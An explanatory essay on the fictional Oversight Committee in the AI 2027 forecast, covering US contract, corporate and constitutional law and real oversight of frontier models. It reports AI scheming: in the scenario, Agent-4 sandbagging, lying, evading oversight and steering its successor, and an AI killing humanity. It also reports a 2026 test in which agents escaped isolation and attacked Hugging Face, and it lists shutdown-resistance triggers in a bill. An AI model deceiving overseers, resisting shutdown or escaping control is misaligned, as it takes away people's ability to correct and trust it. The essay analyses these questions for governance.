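# The Oversight Committee in the AI 2027 scenario

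## The scenario and the committee's part in it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence as a story that runs from mid-2025 to about 2030, much of it month by month. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it hands its research over to its own AI systems. In October 2027, the US government and the company's leadership form a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using a model that may be working against it. The scenario has two endings, and the vote is 6–4 in both. In one, the committee votes to continue, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it votes to slow down, humanity survives, and a committee of ten to twenty people ends up commanding a superintelligence, an AI much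 better than the best human at every cognitive task.

### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work on OpenAI's governance team. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote internal reports there on how the race to human-level AI might unfold, and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs, and the group cites that scenario's record as a reason to take AI 2027 seriously. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, the American policy research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers, and Romeo Dean was finishing computer science degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer,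 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and rewrote the group's material so that people would want to read it. None of these biographies mentions a job in government.

According to the *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started again. The project also drew on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance, and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play officials, companies or AIs to explore how a crisis might unfold. These exercises can reveal moves that the writers had not thought of, but they are much weaker evidence of how often real officials would make those moves.

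All this work made the story specific. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague claim is more likely to come true but a detailed one gives people something to examine, so the group aimed for as much plausibility as its level of detail allowed. For example, it seems fairly safe to guess that a frightened government would want some control over a company like OpenBrain. It is a much narrower guess that the government would get this control through a joint management committee that is created by amending a contract and splits 6–4.

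### From automated research to the vote

By the time the committee exists, trouble has been building for most of a year. OpenBrain's strategy is to have AIs do AI research, and in January 2027 its model Agent-2 triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. The theft benefits DeepCent, China's leading AI company in the scenario. From then on, anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to answer the objection that DeepCent won't. Agent-3 overtakes the best human programmers in March. Agent-4 arrives in September, with 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

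OpenBrain trains each model to follow a Spec, a written document of goals, rules and principles. (OpenAI uses the same word for its real document, while Anthropic calls its own a constitution.) But the company cannot look inside the model to confirm that the training worked. A model is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Agent-3 has a milder form of misalignment, in which it aims for results that look good to its overseers but does not plot against them. Agent-4 has a worse form, called adversarial misalignment, in which it recognises that its aims conflict with the company's and schemes to protect them. AI 2027 traces this to training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can reliably reward honesty only where the answer can be checked. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that they are very unsure what goals such a system would have.

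The safety staff have two clues that Agent-4 may be misaligned. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests the model had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Either clue alone could be an accident. The staff write a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3, but the executives hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

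In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, which has also begun to worry about one private company having so much power, expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee. Researchers present the committee with the arguments for and against stopping Agent-4, and the committee votes.

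In AI 2027's list of milestones, an AI better than any human at AI research arrives in August 2027, and superintelligence follows in December if the race continues. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, so a vote for caution delays it by about four months.

### The two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and within months most senior officials in Washington rely on Agent-5 for advice. China's AI is misaligned too. In 2029 the two systems arrange a peace treaty under which both countries switch to a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. People believe it will look after everyone, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs. Robot factories spread across the planet. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans in its way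 and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They catch the isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacements, the Safer models, at first reason in English that people can read. To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Safer-4, the superintelligence, turns out to be aligned. It makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, offering a share of the resources of space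 in return for cooperation. Poverty and many diseases disappear, and by about 2030 countries are joining a world government that uses the United Nations' name and is controlled by the United States.

The Oversight Committee appears in the text at these points:

| Date | Ending | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Both | It comes into being, hears the researchers and votes 6–4. |
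| November 2027 | Race | Agent-5 manages the evidence that reaches it. The members are delighted with Agent-5's plans, and OpenBrain gives the model more autonomy. |
| 2029 | Race | A footnote compares the endings: misaligned AIs shape posterity in this one, the committee in the other. |
| November 2027 | Slowdown | Now made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, the President among them, it takes charge of changes to the Spec. |
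| February 2028 | Slowdown | The President consults it, then chooses to try to defeat China instead of making a deal. |
| March 2028 | Slowdown | It grants both major parties equal use of Safer-3 in the election campaign and puts off the question of whose interests the Spec should serve. |
| September 2028 | Slowdown | Enough members vote to keep the election fair. The Vice President tells voters, without details, that a group of experts controls the AI. |
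| 2030 | Slowdown | In an appendix, the authors suppose that the members already know whether their hold on power is secure. They leave open whether the committee gives that power up. |

In the race ending, the committee appears in only one scene after the vote. Almost all the detail about its rules and later conduct comes from the slowdown ending.

The AI Futures Project's short summary of AI 2027 does not quite match the full text. The summary assigns the October decision to OpenBrain and senior Defense Department officials, and points out that they would lose a lot of power by slowing down. The full text mentions only "several government employees" alongside the company's leadership. The summary also labels the last stage of the slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover", which is blunter than the appendix, where the committee could plausibly either surrender power or keep it.

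### How far the authors stand behind it

Kokotajlo and colleagues call AI 2027 a forecast, not a recommendation. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They think the committee should vote to slow down, but they reject many of the other choices in both endings, and they consider the slowdown ending optimistic about how easily the technical problem of alignment could be solved. In that ending, they say, humanity muddles through with the help of luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it.

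The committee also appears in the less certain half of the story. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 largely extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research and forecasting errors compound. AI 2027 describes it as plausible that events in 2027 could unfold up to five times slower or faster than written.

The committee is a guess at what a frightened administration would improvise, so it would be unfair to criticise it as a proposal. What happens to it later is a further guess, which depends on a vote outcome the authors thought less likely and on alignment research going unusually well. The authors promised to set out their own policy proposals separately. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentions that they had published *AI 2040: Plan A* by August 2026, and the group now points readers there for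 the international agreement it favours.

### How the dates have moved

When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for human-level AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later because progress could take decades longer than expected, but human-level AI could not arrive before the forecast was made. The scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication.

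Press reports later compared his newer, longer median with what the group had said in 2025, as if the two were the same kind of number. The group called this comparison wrong in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

Kokotajlo's dates got later for a while. At the end of 2025, his median for the full automation of coding was late 2029, compared with March 2027 for a similar milestone in the story. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median earlier, to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the three expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*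 put it at 70–90%.

The latest forecast, from 10 November 2026, is a much bigger jump. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down by much. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The scenario places that milestone in August 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expects the earliest dates of the group, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

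An estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR judged that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. Their median dates for the superhuman researcher now range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. They published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

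The forecast moved this far in three months, and one report was the largest influence, so it could move back. If it holds, a real government would have less than a year from November 2026, about as long as the fictional one has, before facing the choice AI 2027 gives to the Oversight Committee.

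## How a contract creates the committee, and what the law would allow

The Oversight Committee originates in a defence contract. In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. Kokotajlo and colleagues specify in a footnote that the contract is an other transaction agreement (OTA), a flexible type exempt from most government purchasing rules. They are "not at all confident" that this is the most likely route and chose it to have something concrete. The contract also has a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act (DPA), so suppliers must fill its orders before anyone else's.

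Over the next year the government asks for more. In February 2027 the President sees a memo of options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers from the technology industry talk him out of nationalising, so he only adds security requirements to the contract. After China steals Agent-2, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. By May, everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance, and by August the White House is wiretapping employees. None of these measures gives officials any say over which model the company runs.

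The leaked memo changes that in October. The White House acts because of three worries: Agent-4 may be misaligned, a private company with its own aims is becoming too powerful, and people are afraid for their jobs. Seats on a committee mainly address the worry about the company's power. They do nothing about jobs, and they help with misalignment only if the people who hold them can judge the evidence.

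The White House amends the contract to set up the committee. It also considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. Employee pressure had a similar effect at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. But OpenAI needed its employees, while most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer usefully contribute by June 2027 in AI 2027, so it is less obvious why their protest would stop a frightened President. Perhaps the White House fears the publicity.

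OpenBrain's leaders go along because they want to stay on good terms with the President, according to the AI Futures Project's summary. According to a footnote in the full text, the executive branch is basically the only actor that can stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, override state laws and hold back competitors.

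The full text of AI 2027 and its summary differ on how senior the officials are, and neither specifies a chair, a term of office or a rule for appointing members. The 6–4 vote implies ten members if everyone votes, but AI 2027 doesn't specify how many of them work for the government or whether the committee's decision binds OpenBrain's board of directors.

### What an OTA covers

AI 2027's guess that the government would use an OTA has held up well. Two months after the scenario appeared, the Defense Department gave OpenAI an OTA worth up to $200 million for prototypes of frontier AI, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. That was more than a year earlier than in the story. In the real deal, however, the company set limits, announcing that every use had to fit its own usage policies. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists two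 later changes to the deal, which moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the listed value by one dollar. Those changes are very different from an amendment that would seat officials in the company's management.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) counts 4,391 OTA actions in the 2022 fiscal year, up from 496 in 2017. An OTA can be a partnership or joint venture as well as a simple two-party deal. The exemptions that make OTAs quick also remove rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition.

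The relevant law is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It allows prototype projects that make the department's personnel more effective or improve its systems, and "prototype" is broad enough to include a business process. A White House lawyer looking for authority to create the committee would probably start with the clause on "innovative business arrangements or structures" that would not be feasible under an ordinary contract. That clause is only one of four alternative conditions for using an OTA, and it doesn't cover managing the contractor. The law also fits the committee's scope awkwardly, because the committee votes on all internal use of Agent-4, most of which has little to do with a Defense Department prototype.

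Congress would also learn of a large deal. If the department expects a prototype project to cost it more than $500 million, a senior official must find the OTA essential to critical national security objectives and notify the defence committees of Congress 30 days ahead. In AI 2027, the leak, the amendment and the vote all fall in October. A 30-day wait would probably push the vote into November, and at Agent-4's pace a month brings about four years' worth of algorithmic progress. The White House could perhaps avoid the delay with an amendment that adds no cost. Even then, Congress's auditor can usually inspect the records of parties to OTAs worth over $5 million. These rules would not let Congress veto the committee, but Congress would know more than it does in the scenario.

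### Whether OpenBrain could agree to it

A company can accept broad limits on its own conduct by contract, so OpenBrain could agree not to run Agent-4 without the approval of a joint committee, much as drug companies set up joint steering committees for shared projects. The promise would be hard to enforce. If OpenBrain broke it, the government could end the contract or sue, but courts usually award money for a breach, and money would do little to stop an AI that is slipping out of control. The officials' power on the committee would therefore depend on how much OpenBrain needed the government's business and goodwill.

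AI 2027 does not say where OpenBrain is incorporated, but many large American companies choose Delaware. Under Delaware law, the board of directors runs the company unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise, and only directors can sit on a committee that uses the board's powers. A contract could give officials who are not directors a veto, but it could not let them vote as the board. Since 2024, Delaware has explicitly let a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will seek that shareholder's approval before acting. The government could use this rule by buying shares in OpenBrain, much as it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Alternatively, OpenBrain's shareholders could rewrite the charter. The scenario includes neither step.

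Directors also owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but courts rarely second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. A board could reasonably share some control to avoid worse treatment from the government. It could also defend a pause, since a model that sabotages its developer's research is bad for shareholders. The defence is even easier for a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI use, because its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. But directors may not abdicate by signing away in advance every important decision about the company's main asset.

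A federal criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, bars executive-branch employees from working on official matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director or officer. In 1996 the Justice Department concluded that the ban covers officials who join an outside board as part of their government job. The committee's government members would need a waiver, an exemption from Congress or a good argument that the committee is not like a board. The statute does not apply to the President, who has a seat by November in the slowdown ending.

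### Public power and private members

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them, while Congress may let the President, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) define an officer as someone who exercises significant federal authority and holds a continuing position established by law, which a contract cannot create.

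The mismatch between the scenario and its summary matters here because the committee's legal authority may depend on who its government members are. The Senate has already confirmed many senior Defense Department officials, and in *Weiss v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court required no second appointment for military officers who took on closely related duties as judges. Confirmed officials could make a fair case that sitting on the committee is part of their job. Several unnamed government employees could monitor a contract, but they would have a weak case for settling questions of national defence by vote.

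OpenBrain's executives hold no federal office. This isn't a problem while the committee decides what OpenBrain does with its own model on its own computers, as in the October vote, because the executives are using the company's power and not the government's. It becomes a problem if the committee begins to exercise public power, especially over other companies.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, fix hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers could have interests opposed to those of the competitors they regulated. *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) concerned Amtrak, the passenger railway, which helped set performance standards affecting the freight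 railways whose tracks it used. A lower court had rejected the arrangement, treating Amtrak as a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose because the government owned most of its stock, picked most of its board and set its goals. The lower court struck the arrangement down again in 2016, partly because Amtrak had a financial stake in the rules it was making for others.

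Making OpenBrain more like Amtrak would therefore not solve the committee's legal problems. Officials could take firmer control, but the company would still have a stake in decisions about its competitors. That problem would be acute once the President merges them into OpenBrain in November 2027. Firmer control would also invite a challenge under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which requires specific authority from Congress before an agency sets up or acquires a corporation to act as an agency.

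The courts accept one kind of mixed arrangement, in which private parties make proposals and government officials decide. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court let coal producers propose prices because a government commission made the decision. By the same logic, OpenBrain's executives could advise and the officials could decide. That would be legally defensible, but it would no longer be a joint committee in which six votes can overrule four.

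These legal objections might not stop the committee in practice. OpenBrain has agreed to it, so a competitor or a shareholder would have to sue, and the case could take months. The objections would probably have more effect earlier, when government lawyers are deciding what to approve and directors are deciding what to sign.

### If OpenBrain refused

Without the company's consent, the government's legal position is much weaker. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he needed authority from Congress. The DPA gives the government some authority over private industry, but its main powers cover production and supply, not seats in a company's management.

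Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, which it does routinely, and compel a company to accept a contract. The government can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary for national defence, though this power has barely been used since the Korean War. Rozenshtein doubts that the Act clearly lets the government demand a product the company does not already make, and the regulations generally allow companies to refuse such orders.

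An order to stop using Agent-4 would be even stranger, because it would use a law for getting things made to shut something down. The best argument for it would rest on allocation. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the President could control the supply of computing power so tightly that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. She adds that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to share this doubt. They write that taking the data centres of unwilling companies would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", and in their slowdown ending the takeover works because the rival CEOs accept token payments and do not sue.

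Presidents of both parties have nonetheless stretched the Act. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. Congress has to keep renewing the Act. A law of November 2025 extended most of it only to the end of January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and the next extension ran to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The administration was still turning to the Act that October, this time to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

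Threatening to use the Act may be more effective than using it. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic unless the company dropped contract terms that barred the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic refused. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and labelled the company a supply chain risk instead.

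The courts then split. In August a California judge found that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label issued under a different rule, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Anthropic's models from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic gave up defence business and fought for seven months over two contract terms, whereas OpenBrain's leaders accept a joint management committee within weeks. OpenBrain is under far more public pressure, but its leaders' consent now looks like one of the less certain steps in the story. The real government also used its leverage to loosen limits on an AI's use, while the scenario needs at least some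 officials who would tighten them.

### Government influence inside real companies

The United States already has several ways to protect the public interest within private companies. Two protect secrets at defence contractors with foreign owners. A third gives the government vetoes at US Steel, which Japan's Nippon Steel bought in June 2025. A fourth, under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, lets competitors cooperate under official supervision.

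| Arrangement | Who sits | What they can block | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security committee under a special security agreement | Government-approved outside directors and company executives with clearances | The foreign owner's access to classified and export-controlled work | Federal industrial security rules and an agreement with the Defense Department |
| Proxy board | Government-approved US citizens, usually at least three, who vote the foreign owner's shares | Almost any interference by the owner, who keeps a say over a few matters such as a sale or merger | The same rules and a proxy agreement |
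| US Steel golden share | One director of the government's choosing; the President holds the vetoes, which pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments after Trump leaves office | Plant closures, moving jobs or the headquarters abroad, and cuts to promised investment | The company's charter and an agreement under the DPA's rules on foreign takeovers |
| Section 708 voluntary agreement | Company representatives, with a government sponsor in the chair and antitrust officials monitoring | Antitrust officials can reject or end the agreement, but nobody can force a company to join | Section 708 of the DPA |

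The security committees come closest to the Oversight Committee in form, but no government employee sits on them. The government vets private citizens, who then serve as directors and also accept obligations to the Defense Department. This avoids most of the problems with appointments and conflicts of interest. BAE Systems, the British arms maker, runs its American subsidiary under an agreement of this kind. A company that breaks the terms can lose its clearance and therefore its classified work. That threat would also work on OpenBrain, whose staff need clearances by mid-2027. However, the rules do not require members to judge whether a product is safe. They exist to keep foreign owners away from secrets, so an American-owned OpenBrain would have to adopt the arrangement by contract.

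The government's golden share in US Steel is a better precedent for blocking a company's decision. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to end steel processing at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration signalled that it would use its veto. The veto is strong because it is in US Steel's charter, whereas the OTA amendment in AI 2027 would not change OpenBrain's charter. But the government got the veto by holding up a foreign takeover. OpenBrain has no foreign buyer, so the White House would need something else to trade for a similar veto.

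The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains that voluntary agreements under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) let companies coordinate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust and contract law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one for medical supplies during the pandemic. OpenBrain and its American competitors might use one to share evidence about misalignment or to slow down together. Section 708 is exempt from the DPA's expiry date. However, such an agreement would not give the government a vote inside OpenBrain, and it could not bind DeepCent.

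### What Congress could add

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more drastic situation, in which the US government has centralised the development of human-level AI in a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this, but proposes safeguards in case it does, based on interviews with specialists. One is a board of technical experts qualified to judge the risks. Congress would give the board binding authority over key decisions, particularly whether to train a new model or widen a system's permissions.

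The proposal would also require the project to make an affirmative case, at fixed checkpoints, that going further is safe. In AI 2027, the worried researchers instead have to persuade the committee that Agent-4 is dangerous, and their opponents only have to call the evidence inconclusive. Since it is inconclusive, a checkpoint rule would favour stopping. OpenBrain could accept such a rule by contract, but the parties to the contract could agree to drop it when it became inconvenient, which they could not do if Congress wrote the rule into law.

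A statute could fill most of the other gaps. It could create the offices, specify who appoints the members and how long they serve, and require reports to Congress. It could exempt officials from the conflict-of-interest law and protect directors from shareholder lawsuits. It could also apply to companies that never signed a contract, with penalties for disobedience.

Congress could not legalise the committee as AI 2027 describes it. The coal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1936 was also an act of Congress, so a new act could not give company executives deciding votes over their competitors. A board of properly appointed experts would avoid that problem. Protecting those experts from dismissal by a President who disliked their decisions would be harder, because since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to give executive officials that protection.

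Congress would probably also be too slow to design a new board between a leak and a vote in the same month. In late 2025, it twice extended a 75-year-old law by less than a year. A law creating the board would therefore have to exist before the emergency, and AI 2027 contains no such law.

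## Who can stop a frontier model today

Congress has not created such a board either. But by December 2026, the Commerce Department, Anthropic's management and a committee at OpenAI had each delayed or blocked a leading AI model. None of them works quite like the Oversight Committee.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee most resembles the Oversight Committee. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee got its present powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about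 safety and security.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, the committee can demand measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company's management refused.

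The Oversight Committee also faces a harder decision than whether to delay a release, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally and stopping it would slow the company's research. OpenAI's committee oversees model development as well as release, but OpenAI has not published the contract terms that define the committee's approval rights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it could order engineers to stop using an internal model.

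OpenAI had to decide whether to stop testing its models in the summer of 2026. The models were being tested for hacking ability when they broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests, but they advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

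Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Employees seem to have decided to carry on as part of their ordinary work, without anything like the hearing AI 2027 describes. A committee can stop a model only if someone tells it about the problem. After the attack, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

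The committee may also lack the time and independence to do more. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Until September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

That month Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second independent director the attorneys general required within a year of the restructuring.

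Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government centre that tests frontier models. He is the closest real counterpart to a member of the Oversight Committee because he works for the government and helps oversee a leading AI company. But in his government job he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. He can still bring his general expertise to overseeing OpenAI, but he can't judge its models on the government's behalf. The officials on the Oversight Committee do judge models for the government, so similar rules would remove much of the reason for having them there.

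### Anthropic delays its own training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the announcement as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

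A leading company therefore gave up time in a close race without being ordered to, which makes the slowdown vote in AI 2027 somewhat easier to believe. But Anthropic postponed a model that did not exist yet and continued smaller-scale research, while OpenBrain would have to switch off the model that is its best researcher. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

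Anthropic is also trying something closer to what the Oversight Committee votes on. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. That delay is modest at today's pace of research, but in the scenario Agent-4 makes two years of algorithmic progress in 14 days.

Anthropic's managers answer to its board and shareholders. They made the decision voluntarily and could reverse it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already criticised this kind of arrangement when companies changed their pace earlier in the year. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

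### The June order against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act is an awkward tool for shutting a model down, but the government has since found another way to do it. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

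The administration feared that hostile users would get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). After almost two weeks, the administration let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, once Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

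The order weakens AI 2027's case for a joint committee. Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but the order took the models offline almost at once. A White House that can do this does not need to bargain for seats in a company's management. It might still want them, because an order is crude and officials outside the company may not know what to ask for.

Such an order would also work less well against Agent-4. The Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's models because it feared misuse. The order reportedly let American employees keep using them. A similar order could lock foreign researchers out of OpenBrain's systems, but by October 2027 in the story, the AI does most of the research. To stop that, the government would have to bar OpenBrain itself from running the model.

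The officials who issue these orders answer to the President. The companies can go to court, but that is slow compared with a two-week ban. According to Nolan, the administration restricted and released models that summer with few rules and little transparency.

### A bill for emergency shutdowns

Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, want to create a more explicit power. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and no company representative would have a vote.

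The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escaped human control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

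A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

These fines might not deter a company that believed it was weeks away from superintelligence. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), enough to pay the maximum fine for about four years. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat.

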